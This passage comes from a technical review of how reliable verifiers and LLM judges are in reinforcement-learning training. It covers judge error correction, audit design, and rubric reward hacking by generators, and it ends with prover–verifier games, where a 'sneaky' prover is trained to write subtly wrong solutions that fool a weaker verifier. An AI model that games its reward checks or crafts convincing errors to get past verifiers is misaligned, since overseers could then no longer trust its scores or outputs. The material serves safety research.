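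Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in a comparison of two different models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. According to its raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with a single set of error rates for both models increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

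Checking that the error rates look similar is not enough. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These were separate models rather than successive versions of one generator, but reusing old rates to compare rounds also assumes that the error rates are shared.

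Freshly estimated error rates can also fail if they rest on too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used only three labeled examples to estimate how often the judge caught titles outside one catalog, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalog fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and computes intervals by resampling both the verdicts and the error rates. The resampling accounts for the small number of labels but still assumes that the error rates are constant across all the cases being judged.

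### Prediction-powered inference

The share of correct outputs in a random audit of the current round is an estimate of *p*. The verifier's judgments on thousands of other outputs can make this estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the verifier's acceptance rate on those other outputs and subtracts the difference between its acceptance rate and the share of correct outputs in the audit.

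Suppose the verifier judges 10,000 outputs in round 3 and accepts 88%. A separate random audit of 500 outputs contains, by chance, slightly more correct outputs than usual: 82% are correct, and the verifier accepts 90%. The verifier's acceptance rate in the audit is 8 points above the true accuracy, so the PPI estimate is 88% − 8% = 80%. This is 2 points below the audit's 82% because PPI corrects for the verifier accepting 2 points more in the audit than in the larger set.

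A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the verdicts count:

estimate = audit accuracy + λ × (acceptance rate on other outputs − acceptance rate in audit)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the verifier out of the estimate. The best λ depends on how informative the verdicts are. As J approaches zero, the best λ does too, so a useless verifier does little harm. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

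Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their variance formulas give the following 95% margins for the running example, with 500 random gold labels and 10,000 other outputs that only the verifier judges.

| Method | Round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points |
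| Rogan–Gladen with fresh rates | ±4.6 points | ±7.6 points |
| PPI | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points |

Combined with the verifier's verdicts, 500 gold labels are as informative as about 950 gold labels alone in round 0, but only about 610 in round 3. The verifier therefore saves the least labeling in round 3, when its judgments have deteriorated the most. In both rounds, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the gold labels alone, even with freshly estimated error rates.

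Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because PPI can be biased when the audited outputs differ in composition from the rest. Drawing the audit at random from the current round's outputs avoids that problem. PPI also does not require verdicts to depend only on correctness, so it still works if a particular writing style fools the verifier. But PPI can't reuse an old audit either. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ has to rely on labels from another model's outputs, removing the bias requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ back into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

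### How many outputs to label

Estimating the false acceptance rate takes more labels than estimating *p*, because only the wrong outputs count. The earlier margin of about ±0.10 assumed 100 wrong outputs among 500. At 95% accuracy, only about 25 of the 500 would be wrong, and the margin would grow to ±0.19. A margin of ±0.10 would take about 1,850 labels at 95% accuracy and about 9,200 at 99%.

These figures assume independent outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin in which the errors of rule-based checkers had a correlation of 0.53 among eight outputs for the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this. If the 100 wrong outputs came in groups of eight with that correlation, they would give about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the margin would double to ±0.21. The audit is better spread over many problems, ideally with one output from each.

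Evaluators can also use the verdicts to decide which outputs to label. In round 3, the verifier accepts 8,800 of 10,000 outputs, of which 1,200 are wrong, and rejects 1,200, of which 800 are wrong. If evaluators label 400 accepted outputs and 100 rejected ones, they will find about 55 wrong outputs among the accepted and 67 among the rejected. Dividing 55 by 122 gives a false acceptance rate of 45%, which is too low because the audit oversamples rejected outputs.

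Reweighting fixes this. Each audited accepted output represents 8,800 / 400 = 22 outputs, and each audited rejected output represents 1,200 / 100 = 12. The verifier therefore accepted an estimated 55 × 22 = 1,210 wrong outputs and rejected an estimated 67 × 12 = 804. This gives an estimated false acceptance rate of 1,210 / 2,014, or about 60%.

The margin is now about ±0.07 instead of ±0.10. Most of the improvement comes from using the acceptance rate on all 10,000 outputs, and reweighting a simple random sample would achieve nearly as much. The choice of sample matters more as errors become rare. At 95% accuracy with the same verifier error rates, reweighting a random sample reduces the margin from ±0.19 to ±0.17, and labeling 400 accepted and 100 rejected outputs reduces it to ±0.15. That margin is still wide because the wrong outputs the verifier accepts are scattered among thousands of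 correct ones.

The same idea works with any rule for choosing outputs, as long as the evaluators know each output's probability of selection. Moya and colleagues use it to estimate how an update would change the probability of hacks, weighting each audited hack by one divided by its chance of being audited. The estimate is right on average if every accepted output has some chance of selection, but very small chances create large weights and noisy results. They never audit rejected outputs, because they assume their verifier makes no errors on them. An audit of a co-trained verifier has to include some rejected outputs to measure the correct-acceptance rate. Evaluators who pick outputs that look suspicious have no selection probabilities, so they can't reweight the results.

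### When the gold labels are wrong

All these calculations treat gold labels as the truth. But some answer keys list only one of several correct answers, and the program comparing answers sometimes fails to recognize an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. In both cases, the gold label marks a correct output as wrong, so a verifier that rightly accepts it appears to have made a mistake.

Gupta and Joshi collected several measurements of these problems. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the answers marked wrong for a model were correct, and had been mismarked because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison failed. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. If an evaluator used the checkers' labels as gold, a perfect verifier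 would appear to accept 38.5% of wrong outputs. Xin tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and the share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the configuration.

The main danger in co-training is that a constant error rate in the gold labels can make the verifier appear to get worse. Suppose the key marks 5% of correct outputs as wrong, and the verifier is perfect. Its measured catch rate is 95% when the generator is 50% accurate, 83% at 80% accuracy, and 51% at 95% accuracy. The measured rate falls because the generator makes fewer real errors, so mislabeled correct outputs make up a growing share of the outputs the key marks wrong.

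If the answer key used in training wrongly rejects answers in an unusual format, the verifier may learn to reject them too, and an audit that uses the same key will count those verdicts as right. The audit therefore needs a better source of labels than the training key, such as experts or a more thorough checker. A panel of stronger models is a less reliable substitute because its members can make the same errors.

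More thorough checkers also make mistakes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhang of MBPP, a set of programming problems, in which an extended set of tests rejected some programs that the original tests had passed. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The survey also reports that Liu and colleagues found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

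Gold labels based only on final answers can also mark flawed solutions as correct. In the divisibility problem, a solver could wrongly count 24 multiples of 4 and 17 multiples of 6, subtract the 8 shared numbers and still get 33. A verifier that checks the reasoning should reject this solution, but an audit based on the answer key would count the rejection as an error. Gupta and Joshi note that whether such a solution counts as correct depends on what the reward is meant to measure. Evaluators therefore have to decide this before the audit and, if the reasoning matters, have experts read it.

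The experts should not see the verifier's verdict while labeling. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which tends to pull human labels toward the judge. Rechecking only the cases where the verifier and the gold label disagree creates a similar bias, because every correction then favors the verifier. Evaluators also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, since both can be wrong about the same output.

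## Runs in which the verifier gets no training of its own

Co-training takes more compute than training only the generator's task, so it has to perform better to be worthwhile. In some generator-only runs, a separate verifier with frozen weights supplies the rewards, so any loss in the verifier's reliability comes from changes in what the generator writes. In others, the generator judges its own outputs, and its judging may change as a side effect of learning to solve problems.

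### Weak and strong verifiers with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. The verifier decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers ran the same GRPO training with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

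In place of gold labels, Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models judged the same responses by the same rubrics, but their judgments were never used as rewards. Their agreement with human graders is within the range of agreement between humans, and the paper treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth.

On responses from the generator before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority vote on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were wrong acceptances, which made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of all its science verdicts. Its false acceptance rate is higher than these shares because the denominator includes only the criteria that the responses failed to meet.

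During training, the researchers measured what they call the exploitation rate on 300 test questions per field. Every 25 steps, they looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier accepted now but had not accepted at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

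A criterion on which the panel splits doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward from GPT-4o-mini climbed steeply, while the reward from the panel improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together, and the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the one with 7 billion.

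The exploitation rate can rise even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the verifier newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 39 of them wrongly. If the generator later runs out of easy improvements, and correct new credits drop from 61 to 21 while wrong ones stay at 39, the rate rises from 39% to 65% (39/60). A criterion that loses its credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next also counts as new. The rate therefore describes the credits gained in the latest updates and can't be converted into a catch rate. The widening gap between the two rewards is better evidence that wrong credits accumulated.

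Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support this reading. The generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The generator trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 wrong credits, and grouped the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited content that the response never stated. In 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a response that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three error types were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.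 This suggests that the generator mostly exploited weaknesses common to rubric verifiers rather than those specific to one model, although such broad categories could hide a shift toward wording that one verifier is more likely to credit.

The panel requires three calls to expensive models for every criterion, so the researchers tested a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the generator's own prompt, sampled ten responses to each question, and computed how much less probable those responses became, per token, without the rubric. The difference approaches zero as the generator learns to answer the same way with or without the rubric. In each of the four main runs, this signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training verifier's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

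Moya and colleagues argue that the training record alone can't guarantee detection of accepted errors. The signal doesn't contradict this, because it also draws on the generator's understanding of the rubric. Four runs in two fields are enough to make the signal a promising stopping rule, but it can't replace an audit because it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

A strong verifier also can't correct for what its rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi found that judges who did not see the rubric preferred the initial model on 78.4% of prompts, while judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, a change that a panel using the same rubric would report as progress.

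### Flawed verifiers beside an exact checker

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, needed no panel because they chose a task whose true score a program can compute. The generator explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain, which combine into 124,416 possible cases. The exact checker goes through these cases to find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. An explanation scores well if it cites all the features in one such set and few irrelevant ones.

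The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, against them for 150 steps. The exact checker scored every output but supplied the rewards only in the control runs.

Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error on explanations they had written to a set pattern. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. If a verifier gives independent yes-or-no verdicts on one correct and one wrong output, its selection error is (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so a selection error of 0.5 corresponds to a J of zero.

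| Verifier that supplied the rewards | Selection error before training | True score after training (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the needed features are cited | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
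| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 (on training cases) | 0.865 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from runs with different random seeds.

The sufficiency verifier is the clearest example of exploitation. Citing extra features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the generator learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. At the end of training, the verifier gave held-out explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667.

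The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly every output contained the right decision, so all the outputs in a group earned the same reward, leaving no differences for GRPO to use. The generator received no update in 137 of the 150 steps. A log of this run would show a perfect reward and a true score close to its starting value.

In the two "stale policy" runs, the verifier's copy of the access rules lacks one rule. "Policy" here means those rules, and "stale" does not refer to an outdated generator or old outputs. At the end of training, this verifier scored explanations about 0.31 and 0.38 below their true scores in the two runs, yet the generators did as well as those trained with the exact checker.

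The language-model judge scored explanations too high at first, giving 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, but it did no measurable harm. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score, so an error that shifts all scores equally cancels out. The gap between reported and true scores therefore predicted harm poorly, and selection error predicted it better. The result for the judge comes from a single run.

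These runs also show that measuring on fresh outputs is not always necessary. An audit completed before training identified the dangerous verifiers because the researchers had included padded explanations in their test cases. Developers can do the same if they can guess what the generator will learn to exploit, which is much harder for open-ended tasks.

Arunkumar and colleagues then related the damage to selection error, weighted by the share of steps that produced an update. Per unit of this weighted error, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). In a replication with different software and hardware, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval was wider, from 1.0 to 10.5.

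The sufficiency verifier lowered the generator's score by 0.218 in the original experiments but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replication runs. The smallest drop was in Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, after weak initial training. When the researchers gave it more initial training, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764 and the drop grew from 0.017 to 0.087. So a verifier may appear safe early on only because the generator isn't yet good enough to exploit it.

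An aggregate score can hide exploitation even when an exact checker produces the score. On real access-control policies that the generators had not trained on, the padding generator had the highest combined score, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest. Real policies often have decisions for which citing almost everything is likely to earn a high combined score. Evaluators would have noticed the padding only by looking at precision separately.

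### What the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 compares

Neither of these studies tracks a catch rate from round to round. When discussing how verifier errors shift during training, Gupta and Joshi cite a catch rate that fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. A reader could think these figures describe a single generator improving over time.

But the figures come from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of two different generators, described earlier, not from rounds of one run. Gupta and Joshi say that the evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning, and that nobody has directly measured whether audits on fixed outputs understate how often a generator in training produces errors it can exploit.

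The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the generator's strength. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from their own family, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, is related to the stronger generator, Qwen3-32B, but not to the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. This tendency can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Zhou and colleagues found that catch rates fell with stronger generators for nearly all of their 15 verifiers, in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning.

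Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the verifier with a better one didn't help much once the generator was strong. They compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers of mathematics solutions. The difference between the two shrank as the generators improved, and with strong generators, filtering by either verifier raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, found a large benefit from a stronger verifier. This is probably both because their generator was a small model and because their verifiers had a written rubric to check against, whereas the verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study had to judge without any reference.

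Evidence from individual training runs with fixed verifiers is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, collapsed. In most of the collapsed runs, the generator settled within about 170 steps on empty outputs, which the judge accepted. In a study by Huang and colleagues, the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from the true reward near step 450. But when Zhang trained on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass, the amount of wrong code that earned rewards did not grow over 800 steps. Unlike an empty output, which is easy to repeat on every problem, a gap in one problem's tests gives the generator no comparable strategy to learn.

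### Models that judge their own solutions

Song and colleagues studied models that judged their own solutions. They used four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote solutions, reasoned briefly about each one, marked it correct or incorrect, and then trained on the solutions it had accepted. The updated model solved and judged the problems in the next round, without any training on its verdicts. The researchers used the answer keys to measure accuracy and the generation–verification gap.

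At the start, the four models solved between 53% and 75% of the GSM8K problems, and their gaps ranged from 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on MATH. It did not last noticeably longer in larger models.

In the first round, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models also learned to present answers in the required format. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly credited the verifier with this extra gain.

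A larger initial advantage did not last longer. The researchers also tested a verifier prompt without reasoning, scoring each solution by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and keeping the top 30%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the initial gap was 7.2 points with this prompt, compared with 4.1 with the reasoning prompt. The larger gap fell nearly to zero after one round.

Song and colleagues measured diversity with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. Over the rounds, pass@*k* rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*. The 7-billion-parameter model became more reliable on problems it could often solve, but it stopped solving some problems that it had occasionally solved before.

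For some tasks and models, the verifier had almost no advantage to begin with, so co-training would have to create one before it could preserve it. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for all four Qwen-2 models tested. A model that lacks the information to answer a question is unlikely to be able to check its own answer. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from checking their solutions, even though these should be easy to check. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of small puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the three smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps close to zero.

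Combining several prompts can improve a self-judge without training it. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model had a gap of 7.5 points with the probability-based prompt and 4.0 with the reasoning prompt. Keeping only solutions that passed both raised the gap to 9.0, because the prompts missed different errors. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probability-based prompt had a negative gap, and adding it turned a gain of 1.8 points into a loss of 5.7.

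### Why the gap closed

The generators had not become so accurate that the gap had to close. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K started at 74.6% and the gap at 3.6 points. If the gap never exceeded that value and training added only what filtering provided, accuracy after three rounds would be at most about 85%. At least about 15% of outputs would still be wrong, so a good verifier could still improve accuracy a lot.

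Worse judging is a possible explanation, but the gap can also close when the verifier's error rates on every problem stay the same. Suppose each round of training exactly reproduces the solutions that the verifier accepted. The odds of a correct solution to a given problem are then multiplied in each round by the ratio of the correct-acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate:

*p*<sub>new</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>) = (TPR / FPR) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

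If the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions to a problem and 30% of wrong ones, the generator's odds of solving it correctly triple in each round. If the verifier instead accepts 30% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the odds fall to a third of their previous value in each round. Suppose the verifier has the first pair of rates on three-quarters of the problems and the second pair on the rest, and the generator starts with a 50% chance of solving each problem.

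| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on problems the verifier judges well | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Accuracy on problems it judges badly | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 73% |
| Generation–verification gap | 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Catch rate on fresh outputs | 55% | 40% | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy levels off at 75%, and the gap approaches zero. The verifier has not changed, but its catch rate falls from 55% to 16% because the remaining errors come almost entirely from problems it judges badly. Diversity also falls, and on those problems the chance that ten samples include a correct solution drops from nearly 100% to about 30%.

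This calculation is a simplification, but it matches the pattern that Song and colleagues found, and two more of their experiments support it. When they repeated the procedure for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with the answer key as the verifier, pass@*k* no longer fell for large *k*. It still fell when the verifier was a fixed 72-billion-parameter model, so diversity can decline even if the verifier doesn't get worse. Song and colleagues attribute this decline to the generator concentrating on wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

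The calculation is also consistent with the gap collapsing faster under the probability-based prompt. That prompt pushed accuracy on individual problems toward 0% or 100% within one round, while judging with written reasoning slightly improved accuracy on most problems.

The self-judging models may also have become worse judges. Accuracy, the gap and pass@*k* can't show whether they did, because all three can change in the same way whether or not judging changes. Testing every saved verifier against every saved generator, as described earlier, would distinguish the two explanations.

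### Majority votes as verdicts

A model can also judge its solutions without writing verdicts, by treating its most frequent answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by B. He and colleagues in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. The gold labels show directly that the judgments of fresh outputs got worse, even though the rule stayed the same.

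This is because the accuracy of majority-vote rewards depends on how the generator's errors are spread. In Zuo and colleagues' study, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong solutions seldom agreed with each other, so even a wrong majority answer rewarded few of them. Suppose that out of ten solutions, one is correct, two share a wrong answer and the other seven each reach a different wrong answer. The majority answer is wrong, but the seven scattered errors rightly earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are correct. If training then moves all the wrong solutions to the shared answer, every reward is wrong.

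Youden's J gives an earlier warning in this example. The vote rejects the only correct solution and accepts two of the nine wrong ones, so J is already −0.22 when 70% of the rewards are correct. J falls to −1 once the wrong solutions converge. Updates can therefore push the generator toward a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct.

Average accuracy can hide the same damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which three models trained on majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The average accuracy of a single sample still stayed flat or rose, because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

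Freezing a self-judge doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure. X. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for its own confidence. Gupta and Joshi report that the generator in that experiment learned to exploit a frozen copy of the scorer by about step 100. A scorer that changed with the generator held up for all 150 steps, though rewards of this type collapsed in other researchers' longer runs.

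Targeted gold labels helped more. In experiments by L. Wang and colleagues, labels for a targeted 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but labels for a random 20% did not.

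## Prover–verifier games: testing the verifier with a generator trained to fool it

Prover–verifier games train a generator to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. They search for such errors deliberately, whereas in the runs described so far, evaluators studied errors that appeared while the generator trained for a high reward. The amount of training the search takes measures how hard the verifier is to fool.

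### A verifier that has to commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced prover-verifier games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, using small neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question using a message from a more powerful network, the prover. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes. The verifier should end up complete, meaning that some prover can convince it to answer yes whenever that is the right answer, and sound, meaning that no prover can do so when the right answer is no.

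Whether the game leads to a complete and sound rule for the verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any message that carries information about the answer, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry none. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, it needs a rule that still works against the most persuasive message any prover can find afterwards. Anil and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this verifier-first game are exactly the complete and sound rules.

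They also warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy during training, because it may have learned to spot a surface feature that happens to accompany the prover's wrong answers. So they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimized the messages directly. In one task, the verifier had to determine the color of a plus sign but could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The verifier from the game scored 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages, while a verifier trained with a cooperative prover scored 0.0 against both. The paper labels these figures both precision and specificity. They must be specificity (the catch rate), because each verifier also accepted every correct case, which rules out a precision of zero.

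### The helpful and sneaky roles

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a team at OpenAI applied the game to grade-school math problems with known answers. One large model from the GPT-4 family played two provers, with a different prompt for each. The helpful prover was trained to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover was trained to convince it with wrong ones. According to OpenAI's shorter web account, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The small verifier stands in for people who have to check the work of a more capable system.

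No real verifier is perfectly complete or sound, so the researchers relaxed both definitions. Approximate completeness requires that a helpful prover is usually correct and that the verifier accepts its correct solutions at a high rate. Approximate soundness requires that the verifier rarely accepts the wrong solutions that a sneaky prover of the same kind finds with limited training.

The verifier gives each solution a score, and the reward depends on how far the score lies above or below the average for the same problem and role. A below-average solution gets −1. An above-average solution gets its distance from the average, with a plus sign if its correctness suits the role and a minus sign if it does not. With invented scores for four solutions to the divisibility problem, the rewards would be:

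| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (33), clearly written | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong (41), smoothly written | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct (33), awkwardly written | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong (35), with an obvious slip | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

The answer key determines the sign of each reward. If the reward were the verifier's score alone, the smooth solution that answers 41 would earn +0.5 in the helpful role too.

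Each round trains the verifier first and the prover second, on separate halves of the problem set. Both restart from their initial weights, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. This data combines solutions from the untrained prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of the solutions from each source are correct, and the verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so more training can't explain why a later verifier is stronger. OpenAI expects this process to help because an exploit that worked in one round enters the next verifier's training data as a wrong solution, so the prover has to find a different one.

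### How the rounds unfolded

Within each round, the helpful and sneaky provers both became steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose but slipped toward the end of each round, possibly because it shares weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. At that point, no score cut-off could accept typical correct solutions and reject typical sneaky ones, so the researchers ended the round and trained a new verifier.

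As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover took more training steps to fall below 10% accuracy, and in later rounds it had trouble writing solutions that were both wrong and convincing.

The errors also became subtler. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The only flaw in that solution is the misread relationship, and all the arithmetic is correct. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low across rounds while the average rose, so the flaws had become more localized.

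### Attacks on a frozen verifier

The growing number of steps is ambiguous because the two provers share weights, so training the helpful role may slow the sneaky one down. To rule this out, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three rewards and up to 8,000 steps per attack.

| Attack | Reward | When it counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | As in the sneaky column above | 95% of solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
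| Correctness first | The verifier's score for a wrong solution, −2 for a correct one | Same |
| Score only | The verifier's score, whether or not the solution is correct | Accuracy falls below 20% |

The attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the training-reward and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

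The score-only attack matters most for co-training because it uses the reward that a generator gets when no answer key is available. The researchers also used this reward for whole training runs. In each round, the generator trained on the verifier's score until the generator's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier trained on gold-labeled solutions from all of the round's checkpoints. With most verifier sizes, the generator's accuracy took longer to collapse in later rounds, though a verifier a thousandth the size of the prover later lost some of the resistance it had gained. Resistance to the other two attacks improved only some of the time, so the protection from retraining on gold labels did not reliably carry over to kinds of pressure the verifier had not faced.

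The researchers also measured how well each verifier judged fresh outputs from the helpful prover. For each problem, they took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and checked whether the verifier's top-scoring one was correct. With two solutions, the success rate is one minus the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues used. The test gets harder with more solutions, because one wrong solution with an unusually high score is enough to fail it.

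This best-of-*n* accuracy rose over the rounds. Because the numbers were equal, a more accurate generator can't explain the rise, but the wrong solutions may have become easier to recognize. The helpful role's reward penalizes convincing errors, which would make wrong solutions easier to recognize even if the verifier didn't change. These measurements pair each verifier with the prover from its own round, so they cover only the diagonal of the verifier-by-generator table.

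### Errors found by search

An audit of fresh outputs can miss errors that are rare now but could become common with further training. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of wrong solutions but always accepts those written in one unusual style, which make up 1 in 1,000 wrong solutions. An audit with 100 wrong solutions has about a 10% chance of including any in that style.

Suppose that training reproduces only what the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts this style ten times as often as other errors, so the style's odds among wrong solutions rise tenfold each round. Over three rounds, its share grows from 0.1% to 1%, then 9%, then 50%, and the catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. A sneaky prover searches for such styles in advance, while developers can still retrain the verifier on what it finds.

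The two measurements also have different units. An attack gives a number of steps, which can be used to rank verifiers but can't be converted into a catch rate or a verification advantage. The attack may also underestimate how well a verifier would hold up in ordinary training, because the sneaky prover uses the answer key to steer toward wrong solutions, while a generator trained on the verifier's score may improve by solving more problems.

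A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because with a limit of 8,000 steps, a failure shows only that this attacker found nothing in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and suggest adding others, including ones that use the verifier's weights.

### The human judging study

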